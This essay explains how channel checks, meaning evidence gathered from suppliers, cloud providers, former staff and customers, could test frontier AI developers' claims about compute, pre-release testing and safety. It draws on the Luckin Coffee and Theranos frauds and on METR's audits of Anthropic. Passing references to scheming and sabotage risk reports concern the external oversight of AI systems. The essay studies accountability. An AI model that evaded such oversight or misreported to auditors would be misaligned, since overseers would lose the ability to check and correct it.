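# Indirect channel checks: testing frontier AI developers' safety and compute claims through suppliers, staff and customers

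## What a channel check is and what it would test at an AI developer

A channel check is research on a company that gathers evidence from its suppliers, distributors, customers and other outside contacts instead of from the company itself. Investors use channel checks to learn how a business is doing before its official accounts appear, or to find out whether the accounts can be trusted. The practice is well established in finance. Applying it systematically to the safety claims of frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) is still a proposal, though researchers and journalists already do parts of the work.

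### An ordinary check

Suppose an analyst doubts a retailer's claim that it sold 10% more goods this year than last. She can't see the tills, but she knows that what a shop buys over any period equals what it sells plus the change in its stock. So she rings the sales managers at the retailer's main suppliers and asks whether its orders rose.

Suppose the retailer bought 100 units from its suppliers both last year and this year, but reports selling 110 this year. If that is true, its stockrooms must hold 10 fewer units than a year ago, unless it bought the extra 10 from a supplier the analyst hasn't called. She then visits a dozen branches and asks the managers about stock. Half-empty stockrooms would fit the reported figure, while full ones would give her reason to disbelieve it. She can do all this without seeing any internal records, and usually without the retailer finding out.

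Real channel checks rarely give answers this clear. In autumn 2026 Apple reported record revenue and attributed nearly all the pressure on its hardware business to supply constraints. Liu's *Apple's results mask uncertain demand as supply constraints ease* (2026), a commentary for the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, cited supply-chain sources who said Apple was less confident internally about its sales volumes than its presentation suggested. A month earlier, supply-chain sources had also claimed that Apple was cutting iPhone 18 Pro production for lack of demand. AppleInsider's *Right on schedule, sources claim iPhone 18 Pro orders have been cut* (2026) disputed that claim, citing the site's own contacts in China, and said the same sources make it every year.

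A parts maker sees only its own orders. An order it loses may have gone to a rival, so one supplier's bad month is weak evidence about the customer. A report of cuts is even weaker evidence if the source reports cuts every year, since he would do so whether or not they were happening.

### Scuttlebutt and expert networks

The method owes much of its fame to the investment counsellor Philip Fisher, who called it "scuttlebutt", sailors' slang for gossip. He described it in a 1958 book, since reissued in *Common Stocks and Uncommon Profits and Other Writings* (2003). According to Scott, in *It's Quality That Counts*, Fisher read a company's financial statements first, then talked to competitors, analysts and anyone else who might know the company, and only then met its management. Beddard, in *Seven secrets of modern scuttlebutt*, says Fisher also wanted to question research scientists, trade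 association executives and former employees.

In his preface to the reissue, Fisher's son Kenneth, also an investor, is franker about the method's difficulties than most who praise it. When he tried it at twenty on a local lumber company, the first few people he approached shut him out because he was unprepared and did not know what to ask. He came to think that the skill lies in the follow-up question, which cannot be written in advance because it depends on the last answer. He also says scuttlebutt can keep investors out of frauds such as Enron, though he makes that claim in hindsight.

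An analyst who knows nobody at the suppliers can pay an expert network for an introduction. These firms find people with first-hand knowledge of an industry, often former insiders at the company in question, and charge clients for calls with them. The expert gets part of the fee. One of the oldest networks, GLG, started in New York in 1998 and has about 1.2 million experts. It bars employed experts from projects about their own employer and requires every expert to agree each year not to share confidential information. The ban on discussing current employers helps explain why so many of the experts are former employees. Simpson Thacher's *New SEC Risk Alert Focuses on Investment Adviser MNPI Compliance* (2022) reports that US regulators found some investment firms tracked these calls poorly, which risks trading on material non-public information (undisclosed facts that would matter to an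 investor).

Expert networks no longer serve mainly hedge funds. Friberg's *Who uses expert networks?* estimates that about 11,200 companies use them in 2026, in a market worth $3 billion. Friberg runs a platform that sells access to the networks and so has an incentive to overestimate, but the split between clients is interesting even if the total is too high. Consulting firms make up about 9% of clients and 46% of spending. On these estimates, the average consulting firm spends well over a million dollars a year, and the average corporate client spends roughly $70,000.

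*Channel Checks*, a page from the research software company AlphaSense, describes a time when only the largest hedge funds could pay analysts to phone suppliers, distributors and customers, at tens of millions of dollars. AlphaSense now sells AI-conducted interviews, and Inex One, Friberg's company, dates GLG's AI-moderated calls to August 2026. These services could make regular checks affordable for a university group or a charity, but it is less clear whether the interviews would be good enough. Kenneth Fisher's firm once mass-produced scuttlebutt by having remote workers phone customers, competitors and suppliers from an operations manual, and he judged the results far less powerful than doing the work oneself on a single company. An AI interviewer can at least follow up on an answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

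### Frontier developers and their compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. According to the research group Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the largest are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

All five need enormous amounts of compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. A model is produced by a training run, a continuous job, often lasting weeks or months, in which a very large number of chips process data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. It continues for as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users. Many chips can do either job, so an outsider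 with a perfect count of a developer's chips still could not tell how much of their time went into training.

Chips also differ in speed, so researchers convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the 8-bit arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, on paper 1,979 trillion operations per second, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million.

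AI developers often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. This helps a checker, because every lease involves a second firm that keeps its own records. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use chips that their parent companies own and divide among several uses. Outsiders know much less about that division, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a wide range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, from around 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

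### What developers report about themselves

A self-report is anything a developer states about itself, from a blog post to an audited filing. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which risks trigger which precautions. Public pledges are looser. A chief executive may promise a government that the company will test its models before release, with no deadline or penalty attached. Securities filings are the strictest self-reports, because a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits and fines. But they are written to inform investors, so they cover safety mainly as a risk to the business.

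A developer can mislead in any of these without stating anything false, because it chooses what to measure. For example, when a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, the platform keeps a share of the payment. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that OpenAI counts only the part it receives as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full payment. On a hypothetical $100 sale where the platform keeps $20, OpenAI would report $80 and Anthropic $100. A developer has at least as much freedom in choosing which safety tests to run and how to score them.

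The developer also chooses what to publish. Microsoft promises in its safety framework to share a model's evaluations and risk classification with the public, while taking care "to protect commercially sensitive information". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes that passage, scores the framework at 58% for transparency. There are good reasons to withhold some details, such as those that would help someone build a weapon. But the company decides what to withhold, and it benefits from looking careful, because customers and investors prefer developers that do and legislators may see less need to regulate them.

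Few outsiders know enough to object. Even reviewers the developer invites can judge only the material it gives them, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) states. Employees know more, and some want to speak. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter in which current and former staff of frontier companies argued for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The report treats such disclosures as something for exceptional circumstances, so they are hardly a routine check on a system card.

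Outside estimates can have the same weakness. Epoch AI calculated the figure of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI from the company's own disclosure of how much electric power its data centres can draw. That calculation doesn't test whether the disclosure was right. To check that, someone would have to ask the firms that supply the chips, the buildings or the power.

### Who surrounds a developer

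| Source | What it handles |
|---|---|
| Chip makers | Design and sell the processors, and know how many they shipped to whom |
| Cloud providers | Rent out the machines, and meter and bill their use |
| Data-centre builders | Put up the buildings and install power and cooling |
| Data-labelling contractors | Write and grade the example answers that developers use in training |
| Outside testers | Probe models for dangerous abilities, often before release and on terms the developer sets |
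| Former staff | Did the internal work or watched it, including decisions about safety |
| Customers | Use the models every day and run into the safeguards in practice |

The rows overlap more than they would for a retailer. Google designs AI chips and rents computing power to rival developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big cloud companies, which include Google, also host models from firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic for their own customers. Google competes with both firms through Google DeepMind. Kenneth Fisher trusted competitors, customers and suppliers because few of them have any reason to see a company unrealistically. A Google manager who answers a question about Anthropic works for its supplier, reseller and rival all at once, and those interests conflict. Answers from three Google departments would also not count as three independent sources.

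The hardware side of the work that the table implies is the furthest along, thanks to groups such as Epoch AI. Journalists regularly interview former staff. On the safety side, the closest things to a channel check are designs for verifying treaties between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors meet employees in confidence, and considers sending every employee to such a meeting so that whistleblowers don't stand out. It acknowledges that this may be impractical at the larger firms in the supply chain, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which have around 100,000 employees each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an international body that approves or rejects a developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to build and use. Inspectors could then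 probably verify that the developer keeps to the safety case, but only with technology that does not yet exist.

Both designs depend on governments agreeing to let inspectors in. A channel checker can start without that agreement, but has to rely on people who are free to refuse, and some of them have signed contracts that require them to refuse.

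## How well such checks have worked in finance and nuclear inspection

One of the most convincing outside checks on record needed almost no cooperation from anyone. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain then listed in New York, reported that its average shop sold 444 items a day in the third quarter of 2019. On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, a short seller (a firm that profits when share prices fall), circulated an anonymous report, *Luckin Coffee* (2020). The report's investigators had sat in the shops and counted 263 items a day per shop.

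### Counting coffee at Luckin

The investigators used 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time staff. From opening to closing, an observer sat within sight of the collection counter, filmed it, and counted the customers who picked something up. Delivery drivers often carry several orders, so for them the observers counted paper bags. Only 54% of the visits produced usable data, because Luckin's staff asked some observers to leave and the investigators threw out any day with more than ten minutes of missing video. The usable data covered a total of 981 days of trading across 620 shops, or 11,260 hours of video.

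The shops averaged 251.2 orders on a weekday and 199.4 on a weekend day. Some shops close for part of the weekend, and the average one opens on 1.79 weekend days a week. The daily average over a whole week is therefore

(5 × 251.2 + 1.79 × 199.4) ÷ 7 ≈ 230.4 orders.

The investigators put the average order at 1.14 items, which gives 263 items a day. Luckin's figure was 69% higher. They also collected 25,843 customer receipts and concluded from them that Luckin was overstating its average price per item by 12.3%.

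An obvious objection to the comparison is that the observers counted between October 2019 and January 2020, while the figure of 444 was for July to September. The investigators pointed to data showing that Luckin's app had 11% fewer daily users per shop in the earlier period, so real sales were probably no higher then. Their sample also leaned towards older shops. Those opened by May 2019 made up 77% of the days counted but only 59% of the chain, and if older shops have more regulars, this would have made Luckin's sales look higher.

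Luckin's own investigation later made it possible to mark the estimate. Luckin Coffee's *Luckin Announces the Substantial Completion of the Internal Investigation* (2020) puts the invented revenue at 0.70 billion yuan for the third quarter and 2.12 billion for the year. Total reported revenue for that quarter was 1.54 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Luckin Coffee shares jump 13% on narrowed Q3 losses, revenue beat* (2019). Real revenue was therefore about 0.84 billion, and the reported figure was 83% above it. The anonymous investigators had found 69% too many items at a price 12.3% too high, which multiplies out to about 90% too much revenue. Some of that closeness may be luck, but it is a remarkable result for people with phones in coffee shops. (US regulators speak of a 45% overstatement, which is the same 0.70 billion as a share of reported revenue.)

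The count worked because nobody came into the shops to collect coffee for the fake sales. *China to punish Luckin Coffee for financial fraud, false publicity* (Xinhua, 2020) reports that China's finance ministry found Luckin had fabricated voucher transactions.

Luckin's internal records would have been less reliable. In its reply of 3 February, Luckin Coffee (2020) denied all the allegations and said its computer system recorded every order automatically and could be verified. According to the US securities regulator's press release, *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting Fraud* (SEC, 2020), employees had created a fake operations database and altered bank records. An outsider invited to inspect the system might have been shown the fake database.

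Luckin also seems to have made a cheaper check unreliable. Its app gave orders sequential pick-up numbers, so an outsider could estimate a shop's daily orders by buying one coffee at opening time and another at closing time and subtracting the first number from the second. In November 2019, according to a message to shop managers that the investigators reproduced, the numbers began to skip at random. The investigators tried this method on 151 of their shop-days, and it gave totals that were on average 72% higher than the orders they had counted, so anyone relying on the pick-up numbers would have found support for the false accounts.

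Another short seller, Citron Research, also used outside evidence but got the answer wrong. *Luckin refutes short sellers' fraud allegations* (Ding, 2020) reports that Citron said app downloads, other data and calls with competitors confirmed Luckin's numbers. A competitor may notice that Luckin is opening shops everywhere, but it can't see how many coffees they sell. J Capital Research's *Luckin Coffee (LK)* examines one of Citron's sources, a study by a Shanghai expert network that tracked only ten shops. Five were of a busier type that made up only 4% of the chain. Even so, the network had concluded that the figure of 444 was probably too high, which Citron apparently missed. J Capital was also betting against Luckin, so it had a motive to find fault.

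For two months, investors heard one short seller call Luckin Coffee's accounts false and another defend them. The shares fell by as much as 81% only on 2 April, when the company announced that its board was investigating (Roeder, 2020, *Starbucks rival Luckin Coffee plunges 81% as it reveals probe into cooked-up*). The SEC credits the discovery to the annual external audit. It's unclear whether the anonymous report made the auditors look harder.

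Few people could afford to repeat the Luckin check, which used 1,510 staff. The Wire China's *The Big China Short* (2020) describes how short sellers positioned themselves to profit from a collapse in Luckin's share price, which is how a check that large can pay for itself. A university group that exposes a false safety claim earns nothing comparable. The Luckin case is also a poor guide to how often such reports are right, because it is famous only because the report was right.

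### The calls nobody made about Theranos

Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, told investors that its portable machines could run every standard laboratory test on blood from a fingertip. In fact it ran tests on other manufacturers' machines. In January 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. The drugstore chain Walgreens sold the tests in its stores, so it was an obvious outsider for investors to ask.

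Lisa Peterson helped to invest $100 million of the DeVos family's money in Theranos. She testified that she had not visited any of the testing centres at Walgreens, called any Walgreens executives or hired outside experts, according to WebJosh's *What red flags Elizabeth Holmes trial exposes investors' carelessness*, a repost of a New York Times article. In Bloomberg's *How Elizabeth Holmes lured rich families to back Theranos*, she explained that probing the Walgreens partnership too deeply might mean "we wouldn't be invited back to invest". An outside tester who needs an AI developer's permission for the next round of access has a similar reason not to probe too deeply.

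Brian Grossman, a hedge fund manager, did far more. His team spoke to industry, regulatory and medical experts, and he went to a Walgreens to have his own blood tested. The Almanac's *Elizabeth Holmes trial defense tries to bolster story of investor who did* (2021) recounts that he expected a fingerstick, but the staff drew blood from a vein in his arm. When he asked Holmes's business partner, Sunny Balwani, why, Balwani replied that Grossman's doctor had ordered a highly unusual test. Grossman also asked to speak to Walgreens, Courthouse News reports, but Balwani put him off, saying relations with the chain were at a sensitive point. Grossman's fund then invested $96 million.

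He had found good evidence against the claim but accepted the company's explanation that his test was unusual. He could have sent ten colleagues to ten more branches, and if most of them had come back with bandaged elbows, that explanation would no longer have been believable. The company's refusal to let him talk to Walgreens was also evidence, though weaker, since honest companies also dislike outsiders calling their partners during a negotiation.

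A call to Walgreens' head office might not have helped. The company had never properly verified the technology, according to Fortune's *Walgreens didn't verify Theranos* (2016). Theranos had reportedly supplied a device for validation with unconventional tests that were hard to compare with anyone else's, and Walgreens still put in at least $50 million. Walgreens also had what looked like independent confirmation. Fortune's *Theranos CEO Holmes faked pharma backing to lure Walgreens deal, U.S. says* (2021) describes "independent due diligence reports" that Holmes sent to the chain, supposedly from large drug companies. She called them confidential, which gave the recipients a reason not to check with the drug companies.

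One of the reports bore the logo of Schering-Plough. Constance Cullen, a scientist there, had worked with Theranos to validate its methods in 2009. The Almanac reports that she testified that Schering-Plough reached no conclusion about them, partly because Holmes was "cagey" in answering questions. Theranos then wrote a favourable report itself, and the version that reached Walgreens had the logo and an even more favourable conclusion.

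An investor who called a Walgreens executive might have heard Theranos's own claims repeated in good faith. Cullen could have told the investor that the report was false, and any Walgreens employee who watched the blood draws could have described the needles. When a counterparty confirms a claim, whoever is checking it should ask how the counterparty knows.

### Evidence from many companies

Two cases can't give a success rate. Research on "alternative data" comes closer to giving one, because it compares outside evidence on many companies with the accounts they later publish. Alternative data is information about a company that doesn't come from the company, such as card payments, satellite pictures of car parks and social media posts.

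Accounting researchers tested the idea on 1.6 billion credit and debit card transactions, worth $69.9 billion, at retail firms from 2012 to early 2016. The cards captured only 1.31% of the average firm's revenue, but card sales had a correlation of 0.78 with the quarterly revenue that the firms reported. Some of that correlation may only reflect that big retailers outsell small ones every quarter. In a more demanding test, when card sales ran ahead of analysts' expectations, reported revenue tended to do so as well.

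The same data showed that managers held back bad news. They were less likely to issue a revenue forecast in weeks when sales were unusually poor, especially early in the quarter. Insiders also sold more shares in poor weeks when the firm had issued no forecast.

Fleder and Shah (2020), in *Forecasting with Alternative Data*, compared revenue estimates based on card data with professional forecasts. They treated a company's true revenue as a hidden quantity that changes over time. Card spending gives frequent but noisy readings of it, and each quarterly report gives an exact total that shows how far off those readings were. Across 34 companies and 306 quarters, their estimates beat the Wall Street consensus 57.2% of the time. That is impressive for a method that used only card data and past reports, but the margin was small, and the median error was less than a tenth lower than the analysts'.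 For one company whose results they print in full, the error ranged from 3% to 22.4% depending on the quarter.

The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting, because Fleder and Shah held out one quarter at a time and fitted the model to the others, including later quarters whose data a real forecaster wouldn't have.

Their method depends on the quarterly reports being true, and its error shrinks the more often true totals arrive. Someone checking an AI developer's safety claims gets no such correction, because no scheduled report gives the real number of skipped tests. She could be wrong in the same direction for years without knowing.

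Cheap data can also make forecasters worse at long-range forecasts. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2021) measured the share of the variation in companies' actual earnings that analysts' forecasts explained. For forecasts one year ahead, the share rose from about 60% in 2000 to about 70% in 2017. For forecasts five years ahead, it fell from about 40% to 30%. Many other things changed in those years, so the trend alone proves little. The paper therefore also examined StockTwits, a social network for investors that started in 2009 and attracted users to some companies sooner than to others. Analysts who covered companies with more StockTwits followers got better at forecasts of less than a year and worse, by a similar amount, at forecasts beyond two years.

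Dessaint and colleagues attribute this to how analysts divide their effort. Card data and social media posts mostly concern the next few months, so when they become cheap, analysts spend more time on the next few months and less on talking to scientists and executives about a company's long-term plans. A team checking AI developers could do the same. If it has good data on chip shipments, it may spend its time refining the chip count and never talk to former safety staff, who are harder to reach and whose accounts are harder to interpret.

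### Nuclear suppliers

Nuclear inspection is the closest parallel in the public sector. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It starts with each state's own declaration of what material it has and where. Inspectors can then visit the declared sites and count and measure what they find. These visits do much less to reveal a plant that the state never declared, because inspectors first need some reason to look for it.

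Suppliers can give nuclear inspectors evidence of a secret enrichment plant. Such a plant needs pumps, valves and high-strength metals, and a state that can't make them all must try to buy some abroad. Suppose a pump maker gets an enquiry from an unknown trading company that won't explain what the pumps are for. The maker may refuse the order. If it also reports the enquiry, an inspector can compare it with reports from other firms, and may notice that the same buyer has asked for matching valves in another country. No seller could see that pattern alone, and refused orders are as useful as completed ones for finding it.

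This approach depends on sales staff who can recognise an odd request, and on firms willing to pass on information about possible customers when they gain little by it. Buyers can hide behind intermediaries. Most of the parts also have ordinary industrial uses, so a single enquiry shows very little, and the reports are most useful for deciding where to look next. A success rate like the one for card data would be hard to estimate, because nobody knows how many secret purchases went unreported.

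### Which claims suit an outside check

Every genuine sale at Luckin ended with someone carrying a drink or a bag out of a shop. This happened hundreds of times a day in thousands of shops, so the investigators could lose nearly half their recordings and still have plenty. A frontier developer's use of chips and electricity is also physical and continuous, so its compute is a promising thing to estimate from outside.

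Suppose a developer says that it delayed a model until the model had passed a safety test, when a manager had actually overruled the result. The manager may have done so only once, in a meeting of six people. Nobody can sample a single event like that or check it against later financial accounts. The card studies didn't measure how well outsiders answer such questions, so neither the 57.2% nor the correlation of 0.78 is a reason for confidence that they can.

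Theranos is a better guide here, though it is only one case. A few scientists and laboratory staff knew whether its technology worked, but most customers didn't. An investor could have learned more from one conversation with Cullen than from many visits to Walgreens, provided that the investor found her and she felt free to talk. Former employees of AI developers are in much the same position, and how freely they can talk depends on their contracts and on whistleblower protection law.

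## Sorting claims by who outside the company could see the truth

Constance Cullen could have settled whether Schering-Plough had endorsed Theranos's methods because the question was precise enough to have a yes-or-no answer. Most safety claims by AI developers are vaguer, so a channel check starts by rewriting the claim until someone outside the company could know if it was false.

### Making a claim precise

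A developer could defend the claim "we test our models thoroughly before release" after almost any amount of testing. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were not hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities. Before the release of Mythos 5.1 three months later, METR (2026) had ten working days of remote access and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic gave it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary. METR disclosed all of this, but a customer who hears only that outside experts tested the model may imagine longer and harder testing.

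A testable version has to state who did what, how much of it, when, and how anyone measured it. For example:

> Between 3 and 14 August, an outside organisation had access to the version of the model that customers later received. It ran 38 tests of whether the model could do AI research without help, and the developer had the results before it decided whether to release the model.

The checker drops the word "thoroughly" because it is a judgement that no source could confirm by observation. For each remaining part of the claim, the checker asks what each source would see if that part were true and if it were false.

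The testing organisation has records of the dates and number of tests, so it could tell if a developer misstated either. It can't be sure that it tested the final version, but once the model is on sale, a customer who has the tests can repeat them. A large gap between the two sets of scores would suggest that the developer changed the model in between. A small gap would mean little, since developers may adjust settings and filters until the last day. Only people who took part in the release decision know whether the managers had seen the results by then, though the tester could show that they hadn't if it sent its results a week after the launch.

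If no source would see a difference between the claim being true and being false, a channel check can't test it, however many people the checker calls. She should report the claim as untestable and move on. Otherwise she may end up with thirty interviews in which nobody contradicted the developer, and mistake them for support.

She may also pick a meaning the developer never intended and then refute it. Luckin's figure of 444 items per shop per day was too precise to misread in this way, but most safety claims are vaguer. She can send the developer her precise version and ask whether it accepts the wording. Refusing every precise version is mildly suspicious, although company lawyers dislike precise promises for reasons unrelated to safety.

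### Which sources could see what

The table below shows how well each source could see whether a claim is true, for eight kinds of claim. "Direct" means that the source handles or watches the thing itself in its work. "Partial" means that the source would notice something that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, but that could have other explanations. The ratings apply only if the source is willing and legally free to answer.

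| Claim about | Chip makers and data-centre builders | Cloud providers | Labelling contractors | Outside testers | Former staff | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Partial | Direct | Nothing | Nothing | Partial | Nothing |
| One training run | Partial | Partial | Partial | Nothing | Direct | Nothing |
| Share of compute given to safety | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Partial | Nothing |
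| Testing before release | Nothing | Nothing | Partial | Direct | Direct | Partial |
| Safeguards in deployment | Nothing | Partial | Partial | Partial | Direct | Direct |
| Use of unreleased models inside the company | Nothing | Nothing | Partial | Partial | Direct | Nothing |
| Security | Nothing | Partial | Nothing | Partial | Partial | Nothing |
| Negative claims ("we have not trained X") | Partial | Partial | Partial | Nothing | Partial | Nothing |

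Several of these cells are debatable. Total compute is marked "direct" because each cloud provider knows exactly how much compute it rents to OpenAI or Anthropic, and these amounts can be added together. That may look generous, since both companies rent from more than one provider and each provider sees only its own machines. For Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, the cell is nearly empty because they use chips that Google and Meta own.

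Cloud providers are rated "nothing" on the share of compute given to safety because, although they meter every machine, they measure only how long the chips run. An experiment to make a model more honest can use the same chips for the same number of hours as one to make it better at coding. If a developer claimed to spend 20% of its compute on safety, its bill would be the same whether it really spent 20% or 5%.

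Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the records an auditor would need instead. Each company would keep a database accounting for all its computing time and recording details of each job, such as who ran it, on which model and for what purpose. They argue that a company that wanted to disguise its work could still defeat the basic version of the method, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A cloud provider would normally have only the hours and the type of chip. Former staff are rated "partial" here because they remember what their own team asked for and received, but few saw the whole split.

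Outside testers can directly see their own pre-release tests, but not those the developer ran itself. Customers can directly see only the safeguards that act on them. Someone who asks for help with a dangerous task finds out at once whether the model refuses, but not whether the developer also flags the conversation for review. Former staff are therefore the people to ask about monitoring claims.

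No source rates better than "partial" on security, and the developer itself might not either, because a thief who copies a model's parameters leaves the originals in place. A former employee can report that too many people had access, which would be useful, but can't confirm that nobody misused it.

A negative claim such as "we have not trained X" is easier to refute than to confirm. One engineer who worked on X can refute it, but hearing from fifty engineers who know nothing of X does little to confirm it, since a company with a secret project would have kept them out of it. Suppliers can help confirm the claim mainly when X is so large that the developer could not have trained it on the chips it had.

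### Models used only inside the company

A claim about testing before release doesn't cover what a developer does with a model earlier. A January 2025 post listed in METR's *Updates* argues that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that pre-deployment testing alone is not an adequate way to manage the risk. By the time those tests begin, the developer's staff may have been using the model to write code and run experiments on the company's systems.

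Outsiders can see very little of how a developer uses its models internally. A cloud provider can't easily tell a model that answers requests from the developer's engineers from one that answers customers. A labelling contractor may grade the answers of an unnamed model, and a tester may receive one a few weeks before release. Either could confirm that the model existed on a certain date, but not what the developer's staff used it for. Former staff do know, but only up to the day they left. Models change every few months, so someone who left in spring may know nothing about the model that matters in autumn.

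Most of the other evidence comes from developers that choose to show it. In the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. SpaceXAI, the only other developer on Epoch AI's list of the largest, did not take part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on its coverage of unreleased models and on how the company reviews a model before its own staff start to use it.

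### Audits and compliance reviews

METR could examine those models because it had inside access, meaning permission to see a developer's non-public records or models, or to speak to its staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that nobody can give meaningful assurance without it. Public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They want auditors to interview staff and to see the inside of the models, the training process, governance records and how the company allocates compute.

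Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, which they call the peak of practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors would see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the companies closest to the state of the art. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only level 4 would let an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

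A compliance review is narrower than a full audit. An outsider compares what the company did with what its own safety framework, or a law, required. This saves some of the rewriting, because a good framework already states who must do what and when. But the company wrote the framework, so the company can pass a review by having promised very little.

In a related exercise, METR reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low, and judges whether the argument holds. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could compare what the public would read with what the company had written. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it cited a staff survey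 whose sample size and wording made the results weak evidence about risk.

The terms of these reviews differ considerably. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Readers can better judge how much weight to give a review if they read its terms before its verdict.

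### What METR found at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced closer access for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as "employee-like". It also explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

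The main result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It examines how much faster Anthropic now improves its models than before, and how much of the difference is due to AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half people full time, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that they also saw benchmark scores for internal models, figures on the compute used for different kinds of training, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model.

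METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought that either Anthropic's older scores were too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

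Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI were also redacted. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report either.

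The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

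Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. Cotra explains that 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for progress at twice the earlier rate, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it.

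No supplier or customer could have found any of this. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a cloud provider monitoring compute use would have seen nothing unusual. Customers use only the released models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at those can still argue that progress kept its old pace apart from a single jump, but that the argument fails once the unreleased models are included. And nobody outside the company could have compared the August report with a private version.

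An outsider can try to work out the acceleration from published figures, as Kwa (2026) did in July. Anthropic had announced that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming a line of code was worth as much as before, Kwa inferred that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with him, and the estimate also relies on Anthropic's own report of its output.

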